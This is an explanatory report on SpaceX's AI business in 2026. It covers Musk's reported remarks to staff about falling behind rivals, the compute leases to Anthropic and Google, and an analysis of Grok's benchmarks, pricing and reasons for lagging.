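# SpaceX as a Supplier of Computing Power to Rival AI Companies: Musk's Reported Remarks to Staff, the Anthropic and Google Leases, and the Future of Grok

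## What is SpaceX's AI business?

On 23 November 2026 the *New York Times* reported that Elon Musk had told the artificial-intelligence staff of SpaceX, his rocket and satellite company, that they were falling behind their rivals. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026), he had also briefly renamed an engineers' group chat "Sell compute because we can't compete". SpaceX was by then renting data-centre capacity to two of those rivals, Anthropic and Google. Their combined rent will reach about $3.9 billion a month in December, when Anthropic has all the capacity it ordered, according to the newspaper's figures as relayed by Faisal (2026) in *Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI*.

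"Compute" is industry shorthand for the processing capacity that AI models need. SpaceX's prospectus for its stock-market listing, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), uses the word to cover processors, networking, storage and power systems. Of these, processors are the expensive part and the one companies compete for.

### Chips, and why they are scarce

Most large AI models run on graphics processing units, or GPUs. Engineers first designed these chips to draw images on a screen by doing the same simple arithmetic for many pixels at once, and AI models need the same kind of work. A model such as Grok, which SpaceX develops, consists of an enormous set of numbers called parameters. Building or using it mostly means multiplying large tables of numbers, and a GPU does thousands of the individual multiplications in parallel.

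Training is the stage in which a developer builds the model. Software shows the model a stretch of text, has it predict what comes next, measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it, then repeats this across a vast body of text. The chips have to exchange results constantly, so a big training run occupies many thousands of GPUs, linked closely enough to work as one machine, for weeks or months.

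Running the finished model, which the industry calls inference, uses chips differently. When someone types a question, the chips work out the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A single answer takes little capacity, but a popular chatbot answers millions of people all day, and it needs more chips as it gains users. Reasoning models, which arrived in 2024, increased demand further because they work through a problem at length before answering and get better results the more processing they use.

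SpaceX can use the same GPU to train the next version of Grok, answer Grok's users, or sell computing time to another company, but an hour spent on one of these is unavailable for the others. Musk's reported complaint to his staff is about this trade-off.

SpaceX names three physical limits on the growth of AI: chip manufacturing, data centres and power generation. It says that a new 100-megawatt data centre usually takes about two years to bring into service, and that American electricity generation grew by 0.1% a year between 2008 and 2023 and has grown by less than 3% a year since. SpaceX has an interest in emphasising limits on electricity, because a shortage on the ground helps the case for its plan to put data centres in orbit, on solar-powered satellites, from as early as 2028. Still, two of its competitors are paying it billions for capacity, which is decent evidence that the shortage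 is real.

SpaceX also depends on other companies for chips. Musk told analysts in August that the company would build exclusively with processors from Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, according to Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO*. SpaceX's plan to make its own chips with Tesla and Intel, called Terafab, had produced only a general framework by June.

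A company can lease out its GPUs if it has more than it needs or gets a better offer for them. Under a compute lease, the customer pays a fixed monthly fee for reserved data-centre capacity, and the provider still owns and operates the building and the machines. In its filings, SpaceX calls such a lease a "cloud services agreement". Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 in one of these deals, according to Engadget's *SpaceX's first public earnings statement shows the financials of an AI company* (2026).

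Companies that mainly rent GPUs to AI developers, such as CoreWeave, are called neoclouds, and the term is starting to be applied to SpaceX. The Information's *How SpaceX’s AI Unit Turned Itself Into an AI Cloud Firm* reported that Musk has embraced "the neocloud business" after some initial reluctance, and that his AI unit held talks over the summer about leasing capacity to Microsoft. The label fits only partly because SpaceX also needs chips for its own model, Grok, whereas a pure neocloud has no model of its own.

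Whether Grok is a frontier model is more contentious. The term ordinarily means a model among the most capable that exist at a given time, so a model can stop qualifying when others overtake it. SpaceX's prospectus defines the term as a leading-edge large language model "such as Grok", which includes Grok by definition. Engadget wrote in August that many observers rank the company fourth, behind Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

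### From xAI to SpaceX

Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a separate company, and it released its first model, Grok-1, that November. xAI gained a reputation for building quickly in 2024, when it put up its first large data centre, Colossus 1, in Memphis, Tennessee. The first cluster of chips there came online in 122 days.

SpaceX compares the 122 days with an industry benchmark of two years, but the comparison somewhat overstates its speed. The benchmark is for construction on an empty site, whereas xAI moved into the shell of an existing factory, and 122 days is the time to the first working cluster, not to a finished complex. The work was still fast. The first cluster at Colossus 2, the larger successor that straddles the state line between Memphis and Southaven, Mississippi, took 91 days. SiliconANGLE reported that the company had 1.4 gigawatts of computing capacity by the middle of 2026, up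 from 0.4 a year earlier. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Musk has spoken of up to 10 gigawatts by the end of 2027.

On 28 March 2025, xAI took over X, the social network formerly called Twitter, which Musk already owned. SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026.

SpaceX's official reason for wanting xAI, a chatbot developer, is to build orbital data centres, because SpaceX can build satellites in bulk and launch them, and xAI knows how to run AI on large clusters. There is also a plainer financial reason: in 2025 the AI business lost $6.4 billion from operations, while the division that sells Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, earned $4.4 billion. The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* (2026) describes Starlink as the source of the cash that pays for everything else.

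Because Musk controlled all the companies involved, accounting rules treat the mergers as a reorganization within one group. SpaceX has therefore restated its past accounts as if it had owned xAI and X all along. This means that comparisons of the AI business in 2026 with 2025 use figures from a year when SpaceX did not yet own it.

SpaceX listed its shares on 12 June 2026, at $135 each, in a record offering. It told investors that most of its future value would come from AI, and estimated the AI opportunity at $26.5 trillion, out of $28.5 trillion for all its markets. *As Grok flounders, SpaceX bets future on beating Big Tech at AI* (2026) compares this with annual American GDP of nearly $32 trillion. Such estimates are salesmanship and deserve little weight as forecasts, but they show how SpaceX presented its AI business. It assigned $22.7 trillion of the AI total to software applications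 for businesses and only $2.4 trillion, about 9%, to AI infrastructure, the category closest to renting out data centres.

SpaceX's largest purchase since the xAI deal followed its applications plan. In the spring it agreed to pay $60 billion for Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, a tool that helps programmers write software using AI models. SpaceX completed the deal in August. Cursor gave it a product that professional developers already used. Sceptics had noted around the time of the prospectus that customers in this market tended to prefer models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

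### Four names and three people

The AI operation has changed its name often enough to confuse anyone reading the coverage in order.

xAI is the company that Musk founded in 2023, and it survives as the name of a SpaceX subsidiary. SpaceXAI is what the operation became after the purchase; by May 2026 the division of that name was in charge of Grok. SpaceXSI dates from 4 October, when a user on X asked Musk about swapping the "AI" for "SI" and he replied that he would make the change. President Donald Trump had told the United Nations in September that American government documents would henceforth speak of "super" rather than "artificial" intelligence. Musk gave no date for the switch, and the unit's account on X still carried the old name when Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026) appeared. Some journalists have adopted the new one anyway: Kitson (2026), in *Musk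 turns to selling rivals compute as AI efforts stagnate*, calls the division SpaceXSI.

SpaceX reports its results in three segments. One of them, formerly called Artificial Intelligence, has been called Super Intelligence since the results for the third quarter of 2026, published on 20 October. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that far exceeds human abilities. The segment's name is not a technical claim that SpaceX has such a system, and the segment includes a good deal that is unrelated to superintelligence, such as the advertising on X.

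Musk is SpaceX's founder, chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman. He also holds shares that carry ten votes each, and SpaceX warned investors before the listing that he could decide any matter put to a shareholder vote, including board elections. He can therefore turn what he tells engineers about how to value a chip into company policy.

Mike Nicolls is president of the AI unit, and Gwynne Shotwell is president of SpaceX as a whole. Bret Johnsen, the chief financial officer, must fund the data centres as well as the rockets and satellites. In August, when the company held about $100 billion in cash and marketable securities, he said in a statement that its finances left substantial room to invest in all of them, Axios reported. The AI business takes by far the largest share of capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips. It accounted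 for $7.7 billion of the roughly $10.1 billion total in the first quarter of 2026.

### What the Super Intelligence segment contains

SpaceX has three segments. Space sells rocket launches, Connectivity is mostly Starlink, and Super Intelligence holds four businesses that have less in common.

One of SpaceX's AI businesses is leasing computing power to other AI companies. It needs data centres, electricity and a small number of very large customers, and its revenue doesn't depend on Grok's popularity.

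Grok is a family of models and the chatbot built on them. Consumers can subscribe at several price levels, and businesses and government agencies can buy separate versions. Developers can pay to connect their programs to it. The family also includes Imagine, which generates pictures and video. Grok 4.5, which SiliconANGLE described as the largest model so far, came out in July.

X earns money from advertising and subscriptions. Grok also draws on the roughly 350 million posts that appear on X each day and gets much of its audience there. SpaceX counted about 550 million monthly users across X and Grok in March 2026, of whom 117 million, around one in five, used Grok's AI features. The rest used only the social network, so accounts that cite the larger number overstate SpaceX's reach in AI.

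Cursor is the newcomer. Its results count towards the segment only from August, so the third quarter includes it for part of the period.

The published accounts do not report these four separately. The segment took in $7.56 billion in the third quarter, making it SpaceX's largest. EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026) reports that SpaceX divided this revenue into just two lines, $538 million from advertising and $7.02 billion from "solutions and infrastructure". The second line must therefore include the rent from Anthropic and Google, Grok subscriptions and the income from Cursor. SpaceX attributed the segment's growth mainly to new cloud agreements, the purchase of Cursor and wider use of Grok, but did not say in that breakdown how much each had contributed. A rise in SpaceX's "AI revenue" therefore does not show whether Grok is selling.

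## What is Musk reported to have told his staff?

The *New York Times* based its report of 23 November on internal SpaceX messages that its reporters had seen and on anonymous sources who knew about the matter. SpaceX did not comment, according to *Elon Musk Reportedly Told Staff SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (Ehsan, 2026). Other outlets retold the story within hours. They agree on most of the events but not always on which claims come from the messages and which from the sources. The distinction matters because a written message is harder to misremember than a remark in a meeting.

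The fullest account is *马斯克承认AI研发落后对手* ("Musk admits AI development lags behind rivals"), published in Chinese by the technology news site IT之家 in 2026. It reports that Musk recently told employees that SpaceX was trailing Anthropic, OpenAI and others, and would therefore do better to rent capacity to competitors than to keep all of it for its own products. Ehsan and Faisal report much the same. All of them paraphrase Musk's comparison between renting and building rather than quoting it directly.

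Faisal credits Musk's remarks about money and chips to "three people familiar with the matter". IT之家 also mentions three people, but has them saying that SpaceX had been leasing out capacity since May and that this was bringing in billions of dollars a month. Company filings confirm the leases, but nothing comparable backs up the remarks to staff. If IT之家 has the attribution right, nobody outside the newspaper knows how many people were the source for the remarks. The *Times* may also have cited the three people for both, and each outlet may have shortened the passage differently.

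### The engineers' chat

Much of the detail concerns a group chat with several hundred engineers from SpaceX's AI division. According to IT之家, Musk posted data there showing the company behind its competitors. The article does not specify what the data measured, and trailing in test scores would mean something different from trailing in users or revenue. It also does not explain how the newspaper learned of the post.

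Musk also told some of the engineers to show in the chat every week that they needed the expensive GPUs they were using. Ehsan's shorter version omits "some", so it reads as if the demand applied to all of them. IT之家, citing an unspecified number of people familiar with the matter, describes weekly meetings at which Musk has engineers explain their GPU use. These meetings and the written reports may be part of the same routine or separate. IT之家 links the closer scrutiny to SpaceX's stock-market listing in June, after which the company had to show investors that it could make money. Musk also began paying more attention to how SpaceX charges people who use Grok.

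The renaming is the best-supported part of the story, because internal messages that the *Times* saw show that Musk changed the chat's name to "Sell compute because we can't compete" in August. The change was brief, though no retelling gives its exact length. Kitson leaves out the month, and anyone who first read the story in late November could take the name as a comment on the business at that time. The business was smaller in August, because Anthropic had been renting since May but Google's contract requires payment only from October.

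Around the same time, according to IT之家, Musk warned staff that anyone who wasted GPUs while the company was behind could lose their job, and he called such waste a betrayal of the team. Faisal reports the betrayal remark but not the threat of dismissal. Both mention the warning right next to the renaming, so it probably comes from the same internal messages, although neither says so outright.

None of the retellings explains what Musk counted as waste. Idle chips are an obvious case, and SpaceX had some reason to worry about them, since IT之家 reports that the first Colossus site ran at less than half its capacity last year. Failed experiments are a harder case, because researchers improve models partly by trying things that do not work, and engineers who fear for their jobs over a bad training run will experiment less.

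There is no report that SpaceX has dismissed anyone under this warning. It laid off around 60 people working on Grok Imagine, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*, which also relied on people familiar with the situation. But Mike Nicolls, the president of the AI unit, gave a different reason for breaking up that team. He wrote in an internal memo, described by IT之家, that the change would align the organisation and its resources more closely with its main business priorities.

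Nicolls also stressed several times at a staff meeting in November that SpaceX was behind Anthropic in AI. Only IT之家 reports this, and it does not identify the source. If accurate, the account is useful evidence, because Nicolls runs the unit day to day and had little to gain from talking it down. It would also suggest that the message to staff did not depend on Musk's mood in August.

### "Revenue per GPU, not benchmarks"

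Ehsan gives the longest version of Musk's remarks to staff about measuring success: "the only thing that matters for competitiveness is revenue per GPU, not benchmarks". Revenue per GPU is income divided by the number of chips that earn it. A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks that developers use to compare models, and a model can do well on one even if few people pay to use it. Musk then said of companies that cannot pay for their chips, "you either go bankrupt or you become a computer rental company", and ended by telling staff to "move the needle on revenue".

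Faisal paraphrases the same remarks and attributes them to the three anonymous people. The length of the quotation suggests that somebody had the text in front of them, but neither writer says that the *Times* saw the message itself. The evidence for the message is therefore slightly weaker than the evidence for the name of the chat.

They also do not date the remark. If Musk made it in August, the month of the renaming, Grok's test scores were fairly good at the time. The Signal, a newsletter, reported that Grok 4.6 had matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent ranking, behind only two models, both from Anthropic. Musk would then have been telling the engineers, with "Not benchmarks", that a good score did not excuse poor sales.

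Musk's message is an odd argument for leasing. He presents becoming a rental company and going bankrupt as the two fates of an AI developer that does not earn enough, yet income from a leased chip counts by his measure like any other revenue. Ehsan concludes that renting wins by this measure until Grok closes the gap with its rivals. In the quoted words, Musk does not go that far and only tells people to earn more. Engineers who build Grok do not negotiate leases, so for them the order can only mean getting more money from Grok's users or doing the same work with fewer chips. Whether a company that wants a better model should judge itself this way is a separate question.

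### What the headlines added

Some of the coverage overstated Musk's reported remarks. The summary of IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'* (2026) says Musk admitted that SpaceX "cannot compete with AI rivals". In the longer accounts, he said that SpaceX is falling behind, which leaves open the possibility of catching up. "Can't compete" comes from the chat's short-lived name, which the summary treats as a serious assessment. The phrase in the headline is also in quotation marks, but it is a play on a proverb, and none of the longer accounts attributes it to Musk or anyone else at the company. Twelve hours earlier, IBTimes UK had run a more careful headline, which said only that he had reportedly renamed the chat.

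The warning about waste grew in a similar way. One version of the headline of *'Sell compute because we can’t compete'* (Udinmwen, 2026), a TechRadar article, calls wasting GPUs "a firing offense" because Anthropic and Google are paying billions for "that exact capacity". IT之家 reports that people might lose their jobs, which is vaguer than a rule, and gives the reason that SpaceX was behind. The rent is a plausible motive, since SpaceX could have leased out a chip that an engineer wastes. But the link comes from the headline, and the chips SpaceX's engineers use are by definition ones it has not rented out.

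A more consequential claim is that SpaceX earns more from renting out computing power than from Grok. Faisal presents this as something Musk told employees, while Kitson presents it as an inference from Musk's worries about his own AI development. The only person IT之家 names in support of it is Nicolas Owens, an outside analyst at the investment research firm Morningstar, who said that SpaceX currently makes far more from leasing than from Grok. The claim may well be right, but it is less clearly an admission by Musk than the headlines imply, and it needs checking against SpaceX's accounts.

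The retellings contain at least one clear mistake. Kitson writes that SpaceX ended an "AI tutoring programme" in September, but Ehsan and Faisal call the project AI companions, and IT之家 calls it an AI girlfriend project, with animated characters that talked to users. The mistake is small, but it shows why the exact wording of any single paraphrase should not be given much weight.

The word "admits", which several outlets used, also makes the concession sound newer than it was. Musk had been saying similar things in public for most of the year. *Not ‘Used to Losing’* (Pearl, 2026) recounts that in March he wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations. *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that in July he said he had been "clearly wrong" about Anthropic and that no company had released a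 model as good as its Mythos and Fable. The *Times* added in November how he put this to his own engineers and what he demanded of them because of it.

### A taunt, a goad or a strategy?

The chat's name is at least partly a joke, since "compute" and "compete" differ by one letter, and its meaning is hard to judge from a secondhand account. Kitson takes it more or less literally, as Musk's judgment that his products were not competitive enough, and interprets the pressure over revenue per GPU as an effort to keep the company out of financial trouble.

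The name can be read as a taunt. Musk gave it to a chat of several hundred colleagues responsible for competing, who would see it every time they opened the conversation. They could not act on it, because engineers do not decide what SpaceX leases. The talk of betrayal fits this reading, and so does the name's quick removal once he had made his point or had his fun.

There is better evidence that Musk was goading his staff to get a result than that he was taunting them. He was making weekly demands of some of the same engineers and telling staff to raise revenue. He also gave a similar speech that month, around 15 August, when he addressed Cursor's staff for the first time as the purchase of the company closed. According to an account by The Information, based on five anonymous insiders and relayed by Pearl, Musk told them that Tesla and SpaceX dominated their markets while xAI had "fallen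 behind", that he was not used to losing, and that Grok badly needed to catch up. He also praised Anthropic, and argued that AI would eventually become too advanced for people to control, so SpaceX had to build it before other companies did. He would have had no reason to say this to a company he had just bought if he had given up on competing in AI.

Musk may also have meant what he said. "Sell compute" fairly described what SpaceX was already doing in August, and it has done more of it since. Musk has also promoted the rental business in public. Faisal reports that at the newspaper's DealBook conference in November, he said Anthropic would most likely want another 10 gigawatts of capacity, about four and a half times what SpaceX had running at the end of October. The second half of the name is harder to explain under the strategic reading. Leasing because SpaceX cannot compete would mean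 leasing in place of Grok, and in August Musk was spending heavily to improve Grok.

The name fits the surrounding evidence best as a goad. The other readings may also be true, since Musk could have been mocking his engineers to make them work harder while also describing, accurately enough, where the money was coming from. But the name is poor evidence that SpaceX has decided to stop competing, and its budgets and the projects it has cut would be a better basis for that argument.

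### Responses since the report

As of early December, neither Musk nor SpaceX appears to have publicly confirmed or disputed the account of the messages, and no member of the AI staff seems to have done so under their own name. As a result, little has been reported about the engineers' side, including how they took the joke.

Musk returned to the subject of leasing on 28 November, when a user on X compared Google and Anthropic as customers. He replied that he was not sure which would buy more, but that Google "has expressed interest in renting more compute from us". Popa (2026) reports in *Musk says Google wants more SpaceX computing power* that Musk gave no details, and could not confirm that the companies were in talks. Google did not answer a request for comment that Bloomberg sent outside business hours. Musk's post was not a reply to the *Times* and did not mention Grok or the chat.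 But five days after the report, he was advertising demand for the rental business instead of playing it down. He could easily have denied the story but did not, which is weak evidence in its favour.

Investors' reaction does not help in judging the report. SpaceX's shares rose 4.35% to $133.35 on the day it appeared, which Faisal took as a sign that investors were unbothered. Ehsan is rightly more cautious, since the whole market rose that day and the investment bank Jefferies had just begun covering the stock with a buy recommendation and a $210 price target.

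## How far behind its rivals is Grok?

As of early December 2026, the newest version of Grok is Grok 4.7, which SpaceX released on 21 September. At that time it was close to the best models on several tests, ahead on a few and far behind on one very important test. Since then, Anthropic has released Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI has released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Google has begun releasing its Gemini 4 models. Musk was therefore right to tell his staff that they were behind, and they are further behind now than in August, when he renamed the chat.

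### Grok 4.7 on the day it came out

SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) lists Grok's scores on seven tests alongside those of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Users can set how long each model thinks before answering. SpaceX ran the rivals at their "max" setting and Grok at "xhigh", except on DeepSWE, where it used the lower "high" setting.

| Test | Kind of work | Grok 4.7 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Fable 5.1 |
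|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Long jobs using typed computer commands | 38.0% | 37.3% | 57.9% |
| CursorBench 4.0 | Longer programming tasks | 46.3% | 41.7% | 51.8% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Software engineering | 71.0% | 72.7% | 70.0% |
| AA Briefcase v1.1 | Office work lasting several hours | 1,657 | 1,487 | 1,678 |
| EEBench | Electrical engineering | 64.0% | 39.4% | 56.4% |
| Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark | Legal work | 19.6% | 2.5% | 6.7% |
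| HealthBench Professional | Clinical reasoning | 56.7% | 60.5% | 62.1% |

Grok beat GPT-5.6 Sol on five of the seven benchmarks and Fable 5.1 on three. The worst result for SpaceX was on Terminal-Bench, where Fable's score was one and a half times Grok's. Terminal-Bench tests whether a model can work alone for hours without losing track of its task, and SpaceX was selling Grok 4.7 as a model for long, difficult tasks. On DeepSWE, the three models were less than three percentage points apart, which is too close to rank them with any confidence.

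Grok's best result is in legal work, where it scored nearly three times as high as Fable. It still failed about four-fifths of the test, so a law firm could not safely leave much work to it.

The office-work scores are Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess that turns many head-to-head comparisons into a single number for each model. Fable's 21-point lead is narrow. On the usual Elo scale, it would win about 53% of comparisons with Grok. SpaceX also reported scores on GDPval, a separate test of tasks that lawyers, nurses, financial analysts and other professionals do. Fable's lead there was also narrow, at 1,735 to 1,695, which means it would win about 56% of comparisons.

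Companies tend to publish flattering results about their own products, and SpaceX's choice of rival models did make Grok look better. The main table compares Grok's programming results with those of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, although OpenAI had a newer model by then, GPT-6 Astra. SpaceX did include Astra in the GDPval comparison, where it scored only 1,542. The main table includes no Google or Chinese models. SpaceX also ran the previous version, Grok 4.6, below its highest setting, which makes the improvement between versions look larger.

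SpaceX's reported scores seem roughly sound. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, ran some of the same tests on Grok 4.6. Its *Grok 4.6* lists 17.2% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where SpaceX reported 20.3%, and 1,538 on the office-work test, where SpaceX reported 1,546. SpaceX got its slightly better results at a lower effort setting, so its figures for Grok 4.7 may be a little generous too. CursorBench deserves more caution because it comes from Cursor, which SpaceX owns. Any bias would probably favor Grok, which makes its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol harder to believe and Fable's first place easier to believe.

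### From two points behind to nineteen

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines several tests into one score. In August, Grok 4.6 caught up with GPT-5.6 Sol at 61 points, behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 63 and Fable 5 at 62 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Kimi K3 scored just below Grok. It comes from Moonshot, a Chinese company that has let anyone download earlier Kimi models. The leaders' scores were so close that a lead of a point or two meant little, and Grok was about as close to a cheap Chinese rival as to the top.

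By early December the same Grok 4.6 had a score of 31, below the median of 43 for models in its price range. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* gives the Claude model a score of 50, apparently on the same scale.

Artificial Analysis had changed the tests that make up the index; Grok 4.6 itself had not become any worse. Harder tests were needed because leading models are difficult to tell apart when they all get nearly everything right. Grok 4.6 scores 88.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, an older version of the test of computer commands, and 93.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It scores only 17.2% on Terminal-Bench 4.1 and 2.9% on a version about scientific research.

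So the August tie probably made Grok look better than it was, because some of the tests had become so easy that they no longer separated the leading models. That supports Musk's reported warning, which seemed odd in the month of Grok's best scores in a year.

The 19-point gap compares a Grok model from August with an Anthropic model released around the start of September, though, so it is not a fair measure of where SpaceX stands today. By SpaceX's figures, Grok 4.7 did nearly twice as well as Grok 4.6 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, so it should score well above 31. But Anthropic also has a newer model, Fable 5.2, which Grok now has to beat.

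### When Grok was in front

Grok has led the field once, in July 2025. Notebookcheck quoted Artificial Analysis as giving the new Grok 4 a score of 73 on its index, ahead of OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both at 70, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 at 68 and Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus at 64. Scientific American also reported that Grok 4 ranked first on the index.

Grok 4 also set a record on ARC-AGI-2, a test made of coloured-grid puzzles. The model has to work out a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new grid. People can manage most of the puzzles, and memorised knowledge helps little. Grok 4 scored 15.9%, about double the previous best of roughly 8%. Newer models have since scored far higher, so the 2025 record doesn't show where Grok stands now.

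Nine months later, Grok was in the second tier. Artificial Analysis' *xAI has launched Grok 4.3* (2026) gave the new version a score of 53 in April, just above Meta's Muse Spark and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a mid-range Anthropic model. That score is not comparable with Grok 4's 73 because the index had changed in between. On the version of the index used in August, Grok 4.3 would have scored 38.

Three Grok models can be compared on that August version, which gives Grok 4.3 a score of 38, Grok 4.5 (released on 8 July) 56 and Grok 4.6 (released on 12 August) 61. SpaceX closed most of the gap with its rivals between April and July, which is very fast for any lab. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) said SpaceX and Meta had forced their way back into the top group after a long time in the second tier.

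Musk then said that Grok 4.7 would arrive in three to four weeks and would "exceed all current models". It took nearly six weeks. Whether it exceeded them all depends on whether "current" means the models available in August or those available by late September. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in the meantime, and that model beat Grok 4.7 on four of the seven tests in SpaceX's own table.

### Is it at least cheap?

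SpaceX's best argument for Grok is its price. Grok 4.7 costs $2 per million tokens a customer sends it and $6 per million it generates. Fable 5.1 costs $10 and $50, and GPT-5.6 Sol costs $4 and $20. A customer who needs good results but not the very best could save a lot by choosing Grok.

Some independent observers agreed when Grok 4.5 came out in July. Musk called the model "Opus-class" but faster and cheaper. In *Notes on Grok 4.5*, Osmani, a software engineer who had been sceptical of earlier Grok launches, thought that, for the first time, the description was roughly fair. That month, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that an average task from its index cost $0.31 with Grok 4.5 and $2.75 with Fable 5, about nine times as much.

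Grok's cost advantage has shrunk since then. Grok 4.6 cost $0.84 per task in August. On the newer and longer tests it costs $4.68, while Fable 5.1 costs $10.85, a little more than twice as much. The saving is still substantial, but it is much smaller than the difference in listed prices, which are five to eight times higher for Fable.

Part of the reason is probably a discount that the headline prices leave out. At each step of a long job, the software sends the model a record of everything done so far, and developers charge less for text that their machines have already processed. Anthropic takes 98% off, which brings Fable's price for such text down to $0.20 per million tokens. The average prices that Artificial Analysis publishes for Grok 4.6 imply about $0.50. Grok is therefore more expensive on the repeated part of long jobs, which are the work SpaceX most wants it to do.

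Grok's low price can win customers for SpaceX, but other models are also cheap, and competitors can cut their prices within days. In July, GPT-5.6 Luna cost $0.21 per task and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 cost $0.26, both less than Grok 4.5. Artificial Analysis wrote that the comparison of cost and quality had changed in eight days. In August, Grok 4.6 was only slightly cheaper than Kimi K3 had been the month before.

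Speed is a weaker argument. SpaceX advertises Grok 4.7 as "twice as fast, at half the price of comparable models", but says the standard version runs at the same speed as Grok 4.6, which Artificial Analysis timed at 70 tokens a second, compared with about 62 for Fable 5.1. SpaceX also sells a version with double the output speed at double the price. That version would be about twice as fast as Fable for less than half the listed price, so the slogan is defensible against Fable. It is not defensible against GPT-5.6 Sol, because the fast version costs the same as Sol for input and 60% as much for output.

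Customers also care more about when a job is finished than how quickly the words appear. Grok 4.6 took 13.9 minutes to finish an average task, slightly longer than the median of 12.7 minutes for models in its price range. At its highest setting, it took about 25 seconds to start answering, more than twice the median.

### What access to X is worth

Grok's access to posts on X should help it answer questions about what happened in the last hour. None of the tests above measures that, so SpaceX may have an advantage that the rankings don't reflect.

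There is no sign that X has made Grok more knowledgeable in general. Grok 4.6 correctly answered 46% of the questions on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from Artificial Analysis. Fable 5.1 answered 67% correctly, the highest share Artificial Analysis (2026) had measured by September.

Grok was better at declining to answer when it did not know. Of the questions it did not get right, it answered about 40% wrongly and declined the rest, while Fable 5.1 answered about 73% wrongly. If the two versions of the test are comparable, both models gave wrong answers to somewhat more than a fifth of all the questions. Grok's caution has some value for a user who does not check answers, but it does not make up for Fable's lead of 21 percentage points in correct answers.

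### Users, businesses and income

Musk reportedly reminded his engineers that test scores do not pay for chips. In March 2026, 117 million people used Grok's AI features, but many of them came across Grok on a social network they were already using, which is different from choosing a chatbot and paying for it.

SpaceX's third-quarter accounts combine Grok's income with rent from data centres, so Grok's own sales have to be estimated. Scientific American reported that the regular version of Grok 4 cost $30 a month at launch, with a $300 package for heavy users. If all of those 117 million people had paid $30, SpaceX would have taken in about $3.5 billion a month, which is a rough ceiling for consumer sales. That is less than the roughly $4 billion a month that Anthropic and Google will together pay once Anthropic has all its capacity, and only some of Grok's users pay anything. The estimate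 leaves out business customers and the $300 subscriptions, but sales from these would have to be very large to change the comparison.

SpaceX has been courting businesses and developers since the summer. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it pitched Grok 4.5 more as a tool for programming and for work a model does by itself than as a chatbot for the public. It trained the model alongside Cursor. It now offers Grok 4.7 in Cursor, in its own programming tool Grok Build, and through outside cloud platforms.

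A business that lets a model act on its systems needs to know how the model can fail. Developers usually publish a "model card" that describes how they tested a model and what risks they found. Forkast criticised SpaceX for releasing Grok 4.6 without one, the second release in a row to lack a card. It also noted that the model did worse on pure programming tasks than its overall score suggested. Both problems put SpaceX at a disadvantage in the market it has chosen.

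SpaceX seems to have partly responded to the first complaint. Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, gave as much prominence to the safety changes as to the model's ability to work for longer. SpaceX says it rebuilt the safeguards entirely, and that only 3.3% of risky requests got past them in a test of computer-security tasks. But SpaceX designed that test itself, so a cautious buyer would still want an independent check.

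### Why did Grok fall behind?

The most obvious explanation is that people have left. xAI had twelve founders, including Musk. Kyle Kosic left for OpenAI in 2024, and Christian Szegedy and Igor Babuschkin left in February and August 2025. Greg Yang stepped back in January 2026. Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba resigned within about a day of each other the following month, by which time half of the founders had gone.

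The timing of the departures fits Grok's slump fairly well. Grok led in July 2025, when ten of the twelve were still there, and was in the second rank by April 2026. A model takes months to build, so the loss of senior researchers can take that long to show. But Grok then gained 23 points on the index between April and August without the people who had left. Their departure may well have delayed SpaceX in early 2026, but it does not explain why Grok trails now.

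Poor use of chips is a more plausible explanation for Grok's lag than a shortage of them. IT之家 reports that Musk said he had added more than a million specialised AI chips after building Colossus 1, yet Colossus 1 ran at less than half its capacity in 2025. Grok 4.7 offers some indirect support for this explanation. SpaceX says that it started from a larger model than Grok 4.6 and trained it for longer on harder problems, many of which take hours to solve, and the scores rose on all seven tests. More processing evidently still improves Grok, so the idle machines probably held it back.

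Another possible explanation for the gap is that SpaceX was late to prioritize long computer tasks such as programming. At the launch of Grok 4, the company showed off a voice that could sing, and Musk predicted that the model would be making watchable films and playable games by 2026. New programming tools were still on the way. A year later programming was the main selling point of Grok 4.5, but it is still where Grok 4.7 loses most heavily to Fable. This explanation best matches the pattern of scores, because Grok is competitive in electrical engineering, law and office work, and weakest at long computer tasks.

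Leasing itself could be a cause, since a chip that Anthropic is using cannot train Grok. IT之家 reports that the growth of the rental business is affecting SpaceX's own AI research. Leasing cannot have done much harm at first, because Anthropic began renting in May and Grok made its largest gains in the months that followed. But after releasing three versions of Grok in the eleven weeks up to 21 September, SpaceX released none in the next eleven, when Google also became a paying customer. The timing suggests that leasing may have slowed Grok's development, but a bigger model that needs longer to train would produce the same pause.

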